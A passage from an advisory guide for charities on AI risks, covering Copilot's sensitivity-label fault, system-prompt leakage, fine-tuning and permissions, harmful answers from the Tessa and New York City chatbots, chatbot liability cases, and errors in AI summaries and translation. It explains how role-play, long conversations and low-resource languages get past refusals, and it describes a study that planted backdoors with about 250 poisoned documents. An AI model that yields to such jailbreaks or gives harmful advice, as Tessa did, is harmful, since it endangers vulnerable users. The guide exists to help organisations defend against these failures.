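The fault therefore lasted about four weeks for some customers, and possibly longer. The Stack notes that it isn't clear whether the fault began on 21 January or people only noticed it then. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft hasn't said how many organisations the fault affected, and that Britain's National Health Service flagged the problem internally.

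Microsoft told The Stack that the user had written the emails, and that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see". This is plausible, since people can read their own sent mail, and it makes the fault less serious than a leak between colleagues. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that didn't work.

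Harm was still possible. Suppose the invented charity's director labels an email about a safeguarding allegation, then asks Copilot to draft a staff newsletter from her recent correspondence. Because the rule is broken, the draft could include details of the allegation, and she might miss them. The Stack asked Microsoft whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations, but Microsoft did not answer that question before publication.

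The Office 365 for IT Pros post describes a test of the rule, run once the fix had reached the writer. He sent an email labelled confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The rule protected the email's content, but the answer still confirmed that such an email existed. If the question had been about a colleague's disciplinary hearing, that confirmation alone could have revealed the hearing.

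### When another company's assistant reads the same files

A rule that stops Copilot from reading a file may not stop other assistants that staff connect. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* reports tests from May 2026 on files in SharePoint, its file-sharing service. ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise could not open a file that the user had no permission to see. But all three read a labelled file that a data loss prevention (DLP) rule had blocked for Copilot.

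Microsoft competes with these products, and testing them on a rule meant to block Copilot rather favours Copilot. The result still matters to a charity that labels its sensitive files and then lets a volunteer connect ChatGPT to them.

According to the same document, when a connector copies files into the other company's storage, ChatGPT and Gemini apply the permissions as they stood at the last copy. If the invented charity restricts access to the "Office 2021" folder on Monday morning, the volunteer might still get the complaint in an answer that afternoon. Connectors that fetch each file when someone asks for it avoid this delay, because Microsoft checks the permission at that moment.

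### What a public chatbot can give away

A website chatbot may reveal anything in its context to any visitor, including the system prompt and any passages retrieved from documents the charity has loaded. A developer can tell the model to keep its instructions secret, but the model may still reveal them when a visitor asks in an unexpected way, for instance by requesting a summary or translation instead of the text itself.

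A leaked system prompt is harmless if it only tells the model to be polite and stick to questions about appointments. But suppose the invented charity has included its duty lawyer's private mobile number in the prompt, with an instruction to give it only to people in immigration detention. The chatbot can't check where a visitor is, so anyone who claims to be detained may get the number. A visitor who gets the chatbot to repeat its instructions will also see it.

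Documents loaded into a chatbot are easier to overlook. A member of staff might upload the office handbook so that the chatbot can explain how to book an interpreter, forgetting that an appendix written for colleagues gives the address of a safe house. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, describes people putting personal information into documents without realising that the files will later go into such a system.

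A chatbot's context should therefore contain nothing that must be kept secret from its users. A public chatbot should draw on a separate folder containing only material the charity would be willing to publish on its website. If a client needs answers about their own case, ordinary software must first check their login and then add only their record to the context.

### Why a customised model can't keep files apart

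Some suppliers offer to customise a model on an organisation's own files. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on those files to adjust the numbers inside it that determine its answers. The invented charity might want a model that drafts witness statements in the style of its best caseworkers.

A document store keeps each file separate, with a list of the people who may open it. When a volunteer searches, the software checks her account against each list and leaves out the files she may not read. When a model is fine-tuned on the files, what it learns from one client's statement affects the same numbers as everything else it learns, so there is no separate part that the software could switch off for the volunteer.

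Checking the model's answers afterwards doesn't solve this. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a model can reveal confidential material in a paraphrase, and that a filter can't detect whether an answer derives from a file the user may not see. They conclude that an organisation should give a customised model only to people allowed to read every document used to train it. The table shows how this rule would apply to three invented caseworkers.

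| Document | Ana may read it | Ben may read it | Carla may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1's file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Client 2's file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Office handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Ben could use a model trained on all three documents. A model for all three caseworkers could be trained only on the handbook, which would teach it very little about witness statements. With hundreds of case files, each open to one or two people, perhaps nobody could use a model trained on them all.

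Microsoft says Copilot Tuning, its customisation service, applies this rule by automatically excluding files that the chosen groups can't access. The service trains on a copy of the files, and itelio's *Customize Copilot for your organization with Copilot Tuning* explains that the customer has to retrain the model if the originals change. If the charity deletes a client's statement from a document store, later searches won't find it, but the deletion doesn't remove what a customised model has already learned from the statement.

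Researchers are trying to build permission limits into models themselves. *Permit* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the model's internal processing according to the reader's permission level. In its example, someone at the lowest level asks for a patient's name, address and ID number and receives only a generic statement. But the study counts a leak only when an answer contains text matching a forbidden field, so it could miss the paraphrases that worry Bhatt and colleagues.

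A supplier may say that a chatbot is "trained on your documents" when it uses retrieval. The charity should ask which method it uses, because the software can check permissions file by file only with retrieval.

### Checks that need no specialist

The invented charity could look for overshared files in an afternoon. The director should test from a volunteer's account, with the volunteer's agreement, rather than her own, because she is supposed to have access to almost everything. An account used for years is better than a new one, because it will have collected old links and folder permissions.

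1. Search the shared drive for "salary", "passport", "safeguarding" and "complaint", and for the same words in the other languages the charity uses. Record where any misplaced file is, without reading more of it than necessary.
2. Ask the assistant ordinary questions on the same subjects, such as why someone is leaving. It may find passages that contain none of the search words.
3. List the folders and links that are open to everyone. Find out who is responsible for each and whether everyone still needs it. Microsoft also advises customers to clean up unused sites and make sure that every site has a valid owner.
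4. Close former volunteers' accounts and review any access that partner organisations have. Copilot's permissions include those given to outsiders, for example through shared channels in Teams.
5. If the charity relies on labels, send a labelled email about an invented project and ask the assistant about it, as in the Project Bunny test.

Microsoft recommends searching as people in different roles, for instance to confirm that finance staff can't reach personnel data. It also recommends asking people whether they can still do their jobs after the clean-up. Otherwise, a caseworker who loses access to a file she needs will probably ask a colleague to email it, and the charity will then have another copy to keep track of.

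It is best to do all this before switching the assistant on. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises limiting a tool to the folders, mailboxes and systems it needs. The charity could start with one folder containing the rota, templates and published guidance, and add others once someone has checked them. The volunteer could then ask about the rota without the assistant searching "Office 2021".

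Even a thorough search can miss a badly named scan or a complaint that uses none of the expected words. The charity should also repeat the checks every few months, because a staff member can share a folder with everyone in seconds.

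## What can go wrong when a chatbot answers the public?

A caseworker has at least some chance of catching a mistake made by an AI assistant used in the office, but a public chatbot answers in the charity's name with no staff following the conversation. The visitor may also be frightened or in a hurry. In the best-documented failure at a nonprofit, the chatbot gave harmful answers to an ordinary question.

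### Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, paid for researchers to develop Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. The original Tessa could only give replies from a limited, prewritten set, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the project, said her team chose this design because AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders.

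In 2022, Cass, which ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, gave the chatbot the ability to compose new replies. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, described a "systems upgrade" with a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. He says NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would have refused. Both could be right if the contract allowed upgrades in general and nobody explained what this one did.

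In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, heard that NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa. She asked the chatbot how it supported people with eating disorders. The reply mentioned healthy eating habits, and when she asked for details, Tessa gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organisation screenshots. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot was due to replace the helpline's staff two days later.

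TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that NEDA blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. Some people may have tried to trick it after the story spread, but by Maxwell's account, she asked an obvious question for a visitor and then asked for more detail, without any trickery.

An earlier warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders organisation sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa steered her away from "unhealthy" snacks. The text was quickly removed, but Cass and the original researchers still disagree about where it came from. Rauws also says that NEDA reported an unsuitable generated answer in early 2023, though Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means. People seem to have fixed individual answers without finding out how the chatbot was producing them.

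As Maxwell pointed out, the diet advice might sound harmless to most people. A supplier's general assurance that a model is "safe" is therefore of limited use to a charity. Suppliers mostly train models to avoid answers that would be dangerous no matter who gave or received them, and weight-loss tips aren't in that category. At the invented refugee legal-aid charity, the equivalent might be advice to contact your embassy about a lost passport. That is sensible for a tourist, but a refugee who follows it could reveal where she lives to the government she fled.

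A chatbot can also fail by saying too little. When Gizmodo tested Tessa before it was withdrawn, the chatbot did not respond to "I hate my body".

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued, even if he had already travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, but the airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

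In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal didn't think that helped Air Canada, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. A charity may not be protected, then, by putting "see our website for details" under each answer.

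A German court reached a similar result in May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, because its chatbot had described the two doctors who run the company as medical specialists. They weren't, and two of the three specialist titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. Aesthetify said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and loaded only correct information into it. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm still treated the answers as the company's own conduct.

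Aesthetify stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the word "specialist". The court took this as proof that the company controlled the chatbot, and said the company could have done the same before launch, since patients were obviously going to ask about qualifications. Aesthetify also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them. The court found no evidence of this and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's.

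The ruling isn't final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records that the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The judges also left open whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a loaded question.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be imposing strict liability, holding companies liable for their chatbots even if they took care. That does not describe *Moffatt*, where Air Canada was liable because it failed to take reasonable care. It fits the Hamm case better, but the association there mainly wanted an order to stop the false claims, and the only money the court awarded was €260 in costs for the association's warning letter, plus interest.

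It is also uncertain how far either case applies to a charity that gives free advice. The Canadian tribunal based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, and the German case applied a law on unfair commercial practices. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that English courts will reason much as the Canadian tribunal did, but says it is still unclear which disclaimers would work. DLA Piper had found no similar American decision by June 2026. However, a California law passed in 2025 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

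I don't expect many charities to escape responsibility by pointing out that the advice was free. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) makes a good moral argument that an organisation would have to answer for the same mistakes if it had hired people to write the text. The harm may also be harder to undo, since money can make up for Moffatt's loss but may not restore a refugee's right to appeal.

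### New York City's chatbot

In October 2023 New York City announced a chatbot to help business owners understand its rules (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, 2023). *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (The Markup, 2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, mentioned the Air Canada case on a panel and said, "That can’t happen to government".

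When journalists tested New York City's chatbot in 2024, it told them that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Anyone who followed this advice would have broken the law. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported that the city left the chatbot online and added a warning not to treat its answers as legal advice, which greatly limits the usefulness of a tool meant to explain the law.

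The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

The city's auditors had examined the chatbot shortly before. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell from statistics whether a chatbot works. The technology office claimed more than 95% accuracy. The auditors objected that the office had calculated this as a share of only the prompts with a recorded answer. As a share of all the questions asked, they calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025.

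The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while the office reported about 2.25%, apparently because it divided by the total number of questions.

Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong. About 97% of questions got no rating, and annoyed users are probably more likely to rate an answer. More importantly, someone who gets a fluent but false answer usually doesn't know it is false, and may well give it a thumbs up. The only way to find such errors is to have someone who knows the rules read a sample of the conversations.

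### Why a chatbot's refusals can give way

Some visitors try to jailbreak a chatbot, for example to make it produce abuse or dangerous instructions.

The safety rules that attackers target come from training, not from a list that the software checks before it answers. Developers show the model many requests that it should refuse and reward it for refusing, which makes a refusal the most likely response to similar requests. That may no longer hold if a request looks different enough from the training examples.

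Role-play can have this effect because the text resembles fiction, so the likely next line is whatever the character would say. Long conversations can too, because every earlier message stays in the context. After fifty friendly, compliant answers, another compliant answer fits the pattern, and the charity's instructions are only a small part of a long text.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2025 that its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had tested, but that this was becoming much harder in some areas. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much effort for one model as for another released six months earlier.

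Suppliers work hardest on those safeguards. A line such as "only discuss appointments" in the invented charity's system prompt has had no comparable testing. If a stranger gets past it, the direct harm will usually be small if the chatbot has no private data and can't take actions. The stranger could have got the same text from other tools, but might embarrass the charity by posting a screenshot of its chatbot insulting refugees.

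The weakness in long conversations worries me more, because it can appear without an attacker. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. Someone who can't sleep before a deportation hearing might talk to the charity's chatbot for two hours and become more desperate. The charity could limit conversation length, but the last message should then give the visitor a way to reach a person.

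### Does safety training carry over to other languages?

Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly from examples in English and a few other widely used languages, and this training carries over only partly to other languages. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests when an attacker could try several such languages, compared with under 1% in English. That model is long out of date, so these figures don't describe current chatbots.

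In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, government institutes tested two models that anyone can download, using more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of using another AI model to mark the answers also varied with both, which is a problem for any charity that hopes to automate its checks.

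Newer commercial models may well do better, but good results in English or Farsi are little evidence that a model will answer well in Tigrinya or Pashto. The invented charity would need a fluent speaker to help test each language. If it has nobody who can read the answers in a language, it can't tell when they are wrong, and prewritten pages in that language would be safer.

Visitors who write in imperfect English can have trouble too. New York's auditors asked the city's chatbot for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got no useful answer. When they changed the last words to "5 year old kid", they got a detailed one. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. This is a failure of usefulness rather than safety training, but it is most likely to affect the people a migrant charity serves. Staff won't find the problem if they test the chatbot only with well-written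 questions.

### When strangers run up the bill

People can use a public chatbot as a free language model. A student might paste in an essay to be corrected, or a programmer might write a script that sends it thousands of requests. The organisation can use the system prompt to instruct the model to decline unrelated tasks, but as with other refusals, this won't always work. Even a refusal costs money, because the model has to process the request first.

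Providers usually charge by the token (a word or part of one). Suppose a provider charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written (invented prices). To answer an ordinary question, the charity's chatbot reads 3,000 tokens, mostly the system prompt and retrieved passages, and writes 300. That costs $0.006 for reading and $0.003 for writing, or just under one cent in total.

The table compares an ordinary month with a script that sends one question every two seconds from Friday at 6 p.m. to Monday at 9 a.m. In the last row, the script sends long texts, so the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 4,000 for each request.

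| Invented case | Questions | Cost without a cap | Time to use up a $50 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 2,000 | $18 | Not reached |
| Script, ordinary questions, one weekend | 113,400 | $1,021 | About 3 hours |
| Script, long texts, one weekend | 113,400 | $15,876 | About 12 minutes |

The student is a minor concern, because even a hundred of the long requests would cost only $14. The danger is automated requests, particularly when nobody is in the office to notice them.

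A monthly cap of $50 protects the charity's money, but anyone with a script can use it up and shut down the chatbot for the rest of the month. A daily cap of $2 works better. It allows about 220 ordinary questions, more than three times the average day's use, and limits monthly spending to about $60. If someone uses it up, the chatbot is back the next morning. The charity should also limit the length of each message and the number of questions per visitor, which would slow the script down without affecting most clients.

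A charity needs to check what a supplier means by a budget. Some settings stop the service when spending reaches the limit, while others only send an email, which staff would not read until Monday if it arrived over the weekend.

### When a person should take over

The International Rescue Committee, an aid agency, runs Signpost, an online information service for displaced people. In 2024, Signpost began a pilot in Greece, Italy, Kenya and El Salvador that used a language model to draft replies to people's questions. Human moderators reviewed the drafts before anything was sent. Staff also assessed whether the answers were safe, centred on the client and sensitive to trauma, qualities that an ordinary accuracy score would not measure.

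With this arrangement, the chatbot no longer offers its main attraction, an instant answer at any hour. The arrangement also requires moderators who have time to read carefully and know the local rules. That is excessive for a question about opening hours, but it seems right to me for one about an appeal deadline, because the answer depends on facts the visitor may not think to mention, such as the date a letter arrived.

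The invented charity could divide its visitors' questions on this basis. The chatbot would answer questions about opening hours, documents to bring and how to book an interpreter. Any mention of a deadline, detention, violence or suicide would bring up a fixed message, written by staff in each language, with a phone number that somebody answers. Ordinary software should trigger this message by looking for certain words, since the model might not follow an instruction to show it. The word list will miss some cases, particularly when words are misspelt, so staff would still have to read the conversations each morning.

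People also use chatbots to tell an organisation something. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* warns that a chatbot can receive a message that invokes a legal right and fail to send it to the right place. A client might type "I want to appeal, please tell my lawyer", get a sympathetic reply, and believe she has instructed the charity. If nobody reads the message until the deadline has passed, an accurate reply won't help her. The chatbot's page should therefore state that messages don't reach a caseworker, and give an address for messages that need to reach one.

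All of this requires people to hand over to. NEDA was about to close the helpline that could have taken Tessa's most difficult conversations.

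## When should AI summaries, translations and search answers not be trusted?

Staff who use AI to summarise a report or translate a letter usually have the original. If one wrong detail could damage someone's case or put them in danger, a person should compare that detail with the original before anyone acts on the AI version.

Suppose a caseworker at a refugee legal-aid charity asks an AI assistant to summarise a 40-page report on a client's country in one page. The report states that police in the north have not stopped arresting people whose asylum claims failed abroad, but the summary states that they have. Because the summary is well written and cites the right page, she trusts it and leaves the report out of the client's evidence.

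### How a model reverses, drops or invents a point

A model writes a summary the way it writes any other text, by predicting one word after another. If a report says that police in the north have not stopped a practice, both "stopped" and "not stopped" would be grammatical after "police in the north have". The report's wording should make "not stopped" far more likely, but a long sentence in the report with two negatives can make the model more likely to write "stopped" by mistake. Unless the developer has added a separate check, nothing compares the finished sentence with the report.

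Omissions are harder to notice. A summary has to leave out most of the report, and the model tends to keep what summaries of such reports usually contain. It can easily drop a sentence on page 31 about a small clan, though that may be the only sentence that matters to a client from that clan.

Fabrication, often called hallucination, means producing a plausible statement that has no support in the sources or in fact. For example, a model summarising a report of an arrest may add a date that the report doesn't give, because sentences about arrests normally include one. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that training encourages fabrication because most tests of models reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't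 know". If the test also deducted half a point for a wrong answer, guessing would score 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" would be the better answer.

An AI model can mark a word it can't read with a gap or a question mark, as a human translator may, but it often doesn't. Any wrong dates it gives look the same as correct ones.

All of these errors are unintentional. People also deliberately plant falsehoods where a model will find them. Comparing a summary with the original report exposes errors in the summary, but if the report itself is propaganda, an accurate summary repeats the lie and passes the check.

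### Answers about news and public rules

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest international studies of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one, according to DW (2025).

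The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the four assistants' answers, though not all of these issues were factual errors. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included missing links and links to pages that didn't support the claim. Gemini accounted for much of this. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of answers, with little difference between the assistants (18% to 22%). The 20% figure is more useful for a charity that wants to know how often the facts are wrong.

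The broadcasters were judging how other companies' products treated their own journalism, and they want tighter regulation of those companies. They also told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. The results are also old. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time, and the share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's own sample had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish press research body repeated the exercise and presented similar results in January 2026.

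Two American tests from 2026 cover newer models. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes one by Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes the other, by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG).

| Test | Questions | Answers with the problem |
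|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, mid-2025 | News, four assistants | 20% had a significant accuracy issue |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections, four chatbots | Nearly 36% had a factual error |
| IFPG, October 2026 | All voter questions, seven products | 5.1% had a clear factual error |
| IFPG, October 2026 | How, when and where to vote | 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate; errors in 5.9% could mislead a voter |

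The gap between 36% and 5.1% is too wide for a few months of progress to explain. The two groups asked different questions and may have counted errors differently, and Forum AI used its own AI model to mark the answers. Results also varied widely between chatbots in IFPG's test. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that IFPG had partly tested Claude through its programming interface, where some safeguards may have been off. IFPG replied that it had compared the interface with the website and got similar results.

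AI answers therefore have no single error rate. But the IFPG figures suggest that AI tools have more trouble with practical rules, which change and vary by place, than with general questions. Charities ask about these rules most often.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no model repeated the main falsehoods about the most sensitive topics. But chatbots gave outdated facts as current and presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, several cited a weekly asylum support rate of £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A volunteer who relied on the old figure could have told an underpaid client that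 her payment was correct.

Another error in the same test shows how a wrong number can look well founded. When asked how many people had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini once answered 12,210. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the 14,526 recorded up to and including 1 August. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August.

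### Summaries with links to their sources

Links make an answer look as if someone has checked it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested how far readers can rely on those links in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The researchers ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026, split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims, and compared each claim with the pages cited for it.

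The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%. The combined 11% is an upper limit because the software couldn't fully collect some pages, such as forum threads and videos, and others may have changed in the meantime (WashU, 2026).

An average overview contained about 13 claims, so even an 11% error rate per claim affects many overviews. Only 41.9% had support for every claim, and the rest contained at least one that the researchers couldn't confirm. If errors fell at random, only about 22% (0.89^13) would have been free of them, so errors evidently cluster in some overviews, but the reader can't tell which. Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of the cited sites had little to do with whether the overview represented them correctly, so better sources don't solve this.

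Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried errors. This finding relies on Forum AI's own automated marking and needs independent confirmation. Longer answers with more citations also contain more claims, which might explain part of the pattern.

These tests measure false statements but not omissions. A study by Georgetown University and the University of Washington counted omissions in summaries that ChatGPT and Gemini models wrote of an animated video of a road accident. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, according to The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026). Video is harder for these models than text, so the rate is probably lower for written reports.

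The typical error in AI summaries of text is to drop a qualification. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared nearly 5,000 AI summaries of scientific papers with the originals and found that several leading models turned limited findings into general ones in 26% to 73% of cases. A similar summary of a country report might change "officials in two districts told researchers that arrests had fallen" to "arrests have fallen".

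### A wrong summary in an asylum case

ACCORD, a department of the Austrian Red Cross, compiles country of origin information, the evidence about conditions in a country that officials and courts use to decide asylum claims. It publishes this information on the database ecoi.net. *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, by Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, describes how ACCORD uses a customised version of ChatGPT to draft short English and German summaries of documents. Staff then check the summaries. The three were master's students at the London School of Economics, and ACCORD was their client.

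Staff found and corrected plausible but invented details in some summaries. The report doesn't give the number of summaries checked or errors found, so readers can't calculate an error rate. It's also unknown how many errors staff missed.

Errors in a short database summary matter even when the full document is one click away, because lawyers and officials use summaries to decide which documents to open. If a summary leaves out a passage about attacks on a religious minority, a lawyer searching for evidence may never find the report. If it falsely reports an improvement in security, an official may start by assuming that the client can safely return. If a caseworker at the fictional charity quotes that false sentence in a legal submission, the other side has an easy way to attack the whole submission.

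Documents from the places refugees flee can also be harder to process. An employee of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, told Edwards and colleagues that Palestinian records lack a standard format, which made it harder for AI models to extract key information from some of them than from others. An average error rate measured on tidy English documents is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a tool will make on scanned foreign certificates.

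### Interviews and witness statements

Transcription tools turn recorded speech into text, and the newer ones can invent words that nobody said. In a 2024 study that made this problem widely known but is now dated, Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper had added whole invented phrases or sentences to about 1% of the recordings they tested. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for instance because they introduced violence nobody had mentioned. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses.

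Later work suggests that transcription tools still handled silence and background noise poorly in 2025, but that developers can fix this. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang et al., 2025) retrained a small part of the Whisper model and cut the text it produced from recordings without speech by more than 80%, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. A charity can't tell from a product's name whether its supplier has made such a fix, but it can get some indication by recording a minute of an empty room with traffic outside and checking what the tool transcribes.

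Asylum interviews contain many of the things that cause transcription errors, including long silences, crying, strong accents and two languages in one recording. One invented sentence in a two-hour interview is a tiny error rate, but if it adds a weapon to the client's account of her arrest, an official could later use it to accuse her of lying.

Translation tools also make rare but serious errors. In 2023, Rest of World, a technology news site, described a case in which a US court refused asylum to a Pashto speaker because her written statement didn't match her interview. She had said in the interview that she was alone during one event, but an automated translation of her statement had changed "I" to "we".

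That case shows what can happen but not how often, and current models translate much better than the tools of that time. Published error rates for asylum statements are scarce, but medical translation has been studied more. Brewster and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT and Google Translate came close to professional translators when translating children's hospital discharge instructions into Spanish and Portuguese, but made more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole. The models have since changed, but they still have less to learn from in languages with less written material online, such as Tigrinya.

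The organisations that Edwards and colleagues studied mostly use AI translation to help staff understand texts, and keep professional translators for public or high-stakes documents. The charity could sensibly do the same. A caseworker can use AI to find out whether an incoming letter is about rent or deportation, but she shouldn't rely on it alone to produce a statement that a client will sign.

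### False pages for AI search to find

The simplest way to plant a falsehood in AI search answers is to publish it online and wait for a search tool to retrieve it. Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, is the best-known suspect. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), apparently to influence chatbots more than human readers.

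In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the ratings, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) then tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. The citations appeared mainly on narrow topics about which reliable outlets had written little. The researchers concluded that gaps in reliable information explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

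The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had spread, and some of its questions assumed the story was true or tried to get the chatbot to write propaganda, so it measured how chatbots behave when pressed on the network's own topics. Alyukov and colleagues used questions closer to those a curious person would ask. Neither test shows how many real users received a false answer, and neither can prove that the network caused a false answer rather than another site with the same story.

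Web search has both helped and harmed chatbots' answers. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that the chatbots in its regular audit answered every question, but 35% of the answers were wrong. A year earlier, they had declined to answer 31% of the questions. Axios reported that some chatbots confused established newspapers with Russian imitations. Blocking known sites isn't enough. According to The Decoder, after Copilot stopped quoting sites in the Pravda network, it used the network's social media posts.

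The newest test is more encouraging. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots with false stories from foreign states, and the chatbots mostly rejected them. AI summaries in search engines did worse but also resisted the stories most of the time (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

AI search is also less reliable on subjects that few trustworthy sources cover, which affects refugee organisations more than most. Many reliable outlets cover the war in Ukraine, but perhaps none has written this year about a particular client's home district. If the only recent pages come from the government she fled, an AI search may report that the district is calm and cite a government site that looks like a local newspaper.

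### Documents added to training data

An attacker can also try to plant documents in the material a model learns from. Souly and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how many documents this would take. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on data that included poisoned documents, each containing a chosen phrase followed by nonsense. They aimed to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

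About 250 documents were enough to poison a model of any size tested, though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

But the backdoor only made the models write gibberish, which is easy to produce and notice. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model quietly misstate asylum law, or that the result would hold for today's much larger models and survive their later safety training. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the company's selection and filtering.

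A charity can't inspect a commercial model for this, and it isn't a good reason to choose one tool over another. It becomes relevant if the charity asks a supplier to customise a model on the charity's own files. Somebody should then know where each file came from.

### Instructions saved to memory

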